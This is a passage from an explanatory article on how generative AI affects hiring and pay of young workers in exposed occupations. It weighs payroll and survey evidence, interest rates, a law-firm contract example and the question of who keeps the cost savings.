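*年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes what changed from earlier versions. Measured the same way, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Most of it comes from firms hiring fewer people, not from layoffs. But the gap shrinks after adjusting for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI was in wide use. When the researchers allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the results depend more on the exact method.

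The earlier figure of a 16% relative fall did make such an allowance, so the rise from 16% to 19% is not a trend. The earlier version also reported that employers had adjusted the number of young workers much more than their pay, mainly in occupations where AI automates the work instead of helping people do it. This fits poorly with Autor and Thompson's forecast about junior engineers, since jobs have fallen while pay has held up. Starting salaries may be slow to fall, or the loss of tasks, which is associated with lower employment in Autor and Thompson's data, may matter more here than easier entry.

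*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a monthly government household survey instead of payroll data. By September 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations was about the same as in an earlier base period, while in other occupations it had grown by about 8%. Among people aged 30 to 49, employment had grown by about 9% in exposed occupations and 4% in others. After allowing for both comparisons, employment of young workers in exposed jobs was about 12% behind. Two other versions of the estimate give about 7%.

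In this survey, young people fell behind mainly because everyone else gained. But the survey covers few young people, so their employment in exposed jobs could plausibly have fallen or risen by 8%.

There is even less evidence that AI has raised unemployment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with the rates in earlier summers and among older graduates and young people without degrees. They found no significant rise, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Jobs in exposed occupations could still be getting harder to find, because a graduate who can't get work as a programmer and takes a job in a café counts as employed, even though the job doesn't teach them to program.

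### What else could explain it

Interest rates are the main alternative to AI as an explanation. American rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and technology firms that had relied on cheap borrowing cut their hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accept in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates affect employment overall, but argue that they poorly explain the unusually large fall in entry-level hiring. But a hiring freeze hits young people hardest whatever its cause, because they are the ones looking for a first job. If the industries that froze hiring also use AI most, the result looks much like an effect of AI.

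The timing is also in doubt. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues this using unemployment benefit claims by occupation and state. If these jobs were already in trouble before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, something else must have started the decline, although AI may have made it worse later. The data have large gaps, though. California, home to much of the software industry, reported no continuing claimants in computing and mathematical jobs in 48 of the 70 months from January 2020 to October 2025.

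An earlier paper by Hosseini and Lichtinger, which Lichtinger summarises, used American résumés and job postings to compare firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that hadn't. After adoption, junior employment at the adopting firms fell sharply relative to the other firms, while senior employment barely changed. Interest rates can't explain this difference if they affected both kinds of firm equally. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those already planning to hire fewer juniors may have had more reason to adopt it.

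AI is probably part of the reason young people find fewer openings in jobs exposed to it. Several kinds of data support this, and the gap has kept widening. How much AI contributes is much less certain, and its effect on unemployment has so far been too small to detect.

### Why better juniors can mean fewer juniors

The hiring data seem to conflict with experiments in which AI narrows the gap between novices and experts. If AI helps juniors most, firms should want more of them. Lichtinger argues that the results differ because experiments give everyone the same task, whereas firms give juniors the tasks that AI does best.

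The timber contract shows how large the difference can be. A junior needs ten hours to draft a contract by hand, so a firm that writes 150 contracts a year needs 1,500 junior hours, most of one person's working year. With AI, the junior needs 20 minutes per contract, or 50 hours a year. An experiment would correctly show that AI had made the junior far more productive and nearly as good as the senior. But the firm would need thirty times as many contracts to fill the same number of drafting hours as before.

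The senior still needs 225 hours to check the drafts. If lower prices double the number of contracts, the firm needs 450 hours of checking and only 100 of drafting. Most of the extra work goes to the senior, who can tell whether a draft is right. The firm might still hire juniors to gather facts from clients or to learn the job, but it wouldn't need their drafts.

EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap* reports on a paper by Tianyu Jiang and Yuqing Wang, who used publication records and a survey of 227 academic economists. Where exposure to AI was greater, the output gap between economists with and without research assistants was smaller, but the gap between juniors and seniors was larger. Juniors used AI more heavily than seniors and were more likely to use agents, so the wider gap doesn't come from juniors avoiding AI.

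Jiang and Wang's explanation is that AI does the execution, such as coding and cleaning data, which was the assistants' job. People still have to know which questions are worth asking, and senior people have an advantage there. This resembles Benzell and Myers's model, in which AI first helps the weaker worker and then multiplies the stronger worker's judgment. In Jiang and Wang's account too, gaps can narrow at first and then widen if AI gets better at conceptual work.

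Jiang and Wang found only weak evidence that AI changed the average number of working papers economists wrote. They also found that after ChatGPT's release, economists without assistants placed a higher share of their papers in leading journals. Publication in economics often takes years, so many of those papers must have been largely written before ChatGPT existed.

A study of social scientists described on ProMarket, a website about economics and politics, seems to show the opposite. Researchers who used generative AI published substantially more papers, with no fall in quality, and the increase was particularly clear among early-career scholars. But this study compares people who use AI with people who don't, while the other measures how the gap between seniors and juniors changes with exposure to AI. A junior who uses AI could outperform a junior who doesn't and still fall further behind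 a senior who uses it well.

### Who gets the rest of the gain

People other than workers can also benefit. AI cuts the firm's cost for a contract from $1,600 to about $630, and the junior's pay for drafting it falls from $1,000 to $33. Who gets the $970 saving depends on competition.

If several law firms compete for the furniture maker's business, they will cut their prices until the customer gets most of the saving. If the furniture maker can't tell a good contract from a bad one and stays with the firm it trusts, the partners can keep the saving. If every firm needs an AI model that only one company sells, that company can charge nearly $970 per contract. Several companies sell capable models in 2026, which limits what any one of them can charge.

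Pay data don't measure what customers gain from cheaper expertise, and an occupation can lose income while the country as a whole gains. Cheaper help with contracts would benefit small businesses that now sign whatever their supplier sends them, and cheaper diagnosis would help patients who live far from a specialist.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, the owners of AI do best when it can work by itself. Computing power that runs autonomous agents earns as much as a person with the same knowledge, because it can always do a task alone instead of advising. If AI can only advise people and computing power is plentiful, some of it stands idle and its price falls to zero. Autonomous AI still raises workers' total income, but more of the income goes to the most knowledgeable people and the owners of computers. A rule limiting AI to advice would make pay more equal but reduce output.

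Companies that use AI seem to share some of the gain with workers. PwC reports that pay and staff numbers are growing faster at the companies most exposed to AI than at the least exposed. Within the most exposed group, the top fifth averaged 163% productivity growth. These are correlations, and successful companies have more money to spend on both AI and staff. The data also can't show what happened to people who never got a job at these companies.

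New kinds of work may absorb some of the specialists whose expertise loses value. Autor and Thompson note that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. But people whose old expertise lost its value rarely get the jobs in new specialties, and nobody knows whether new specialties will appear quickly enough this time.

As a hedge, Autor and Thompson propose giving every person a stake in productive assets from birth, so that people whose skills lose value would still receive part of the income from the machines. The stake would be worth most if AI's owners kept most of the gains. If competition passed the gains on to customers, the dividends would be small, but the goods and services affected by AI would be cheaper.
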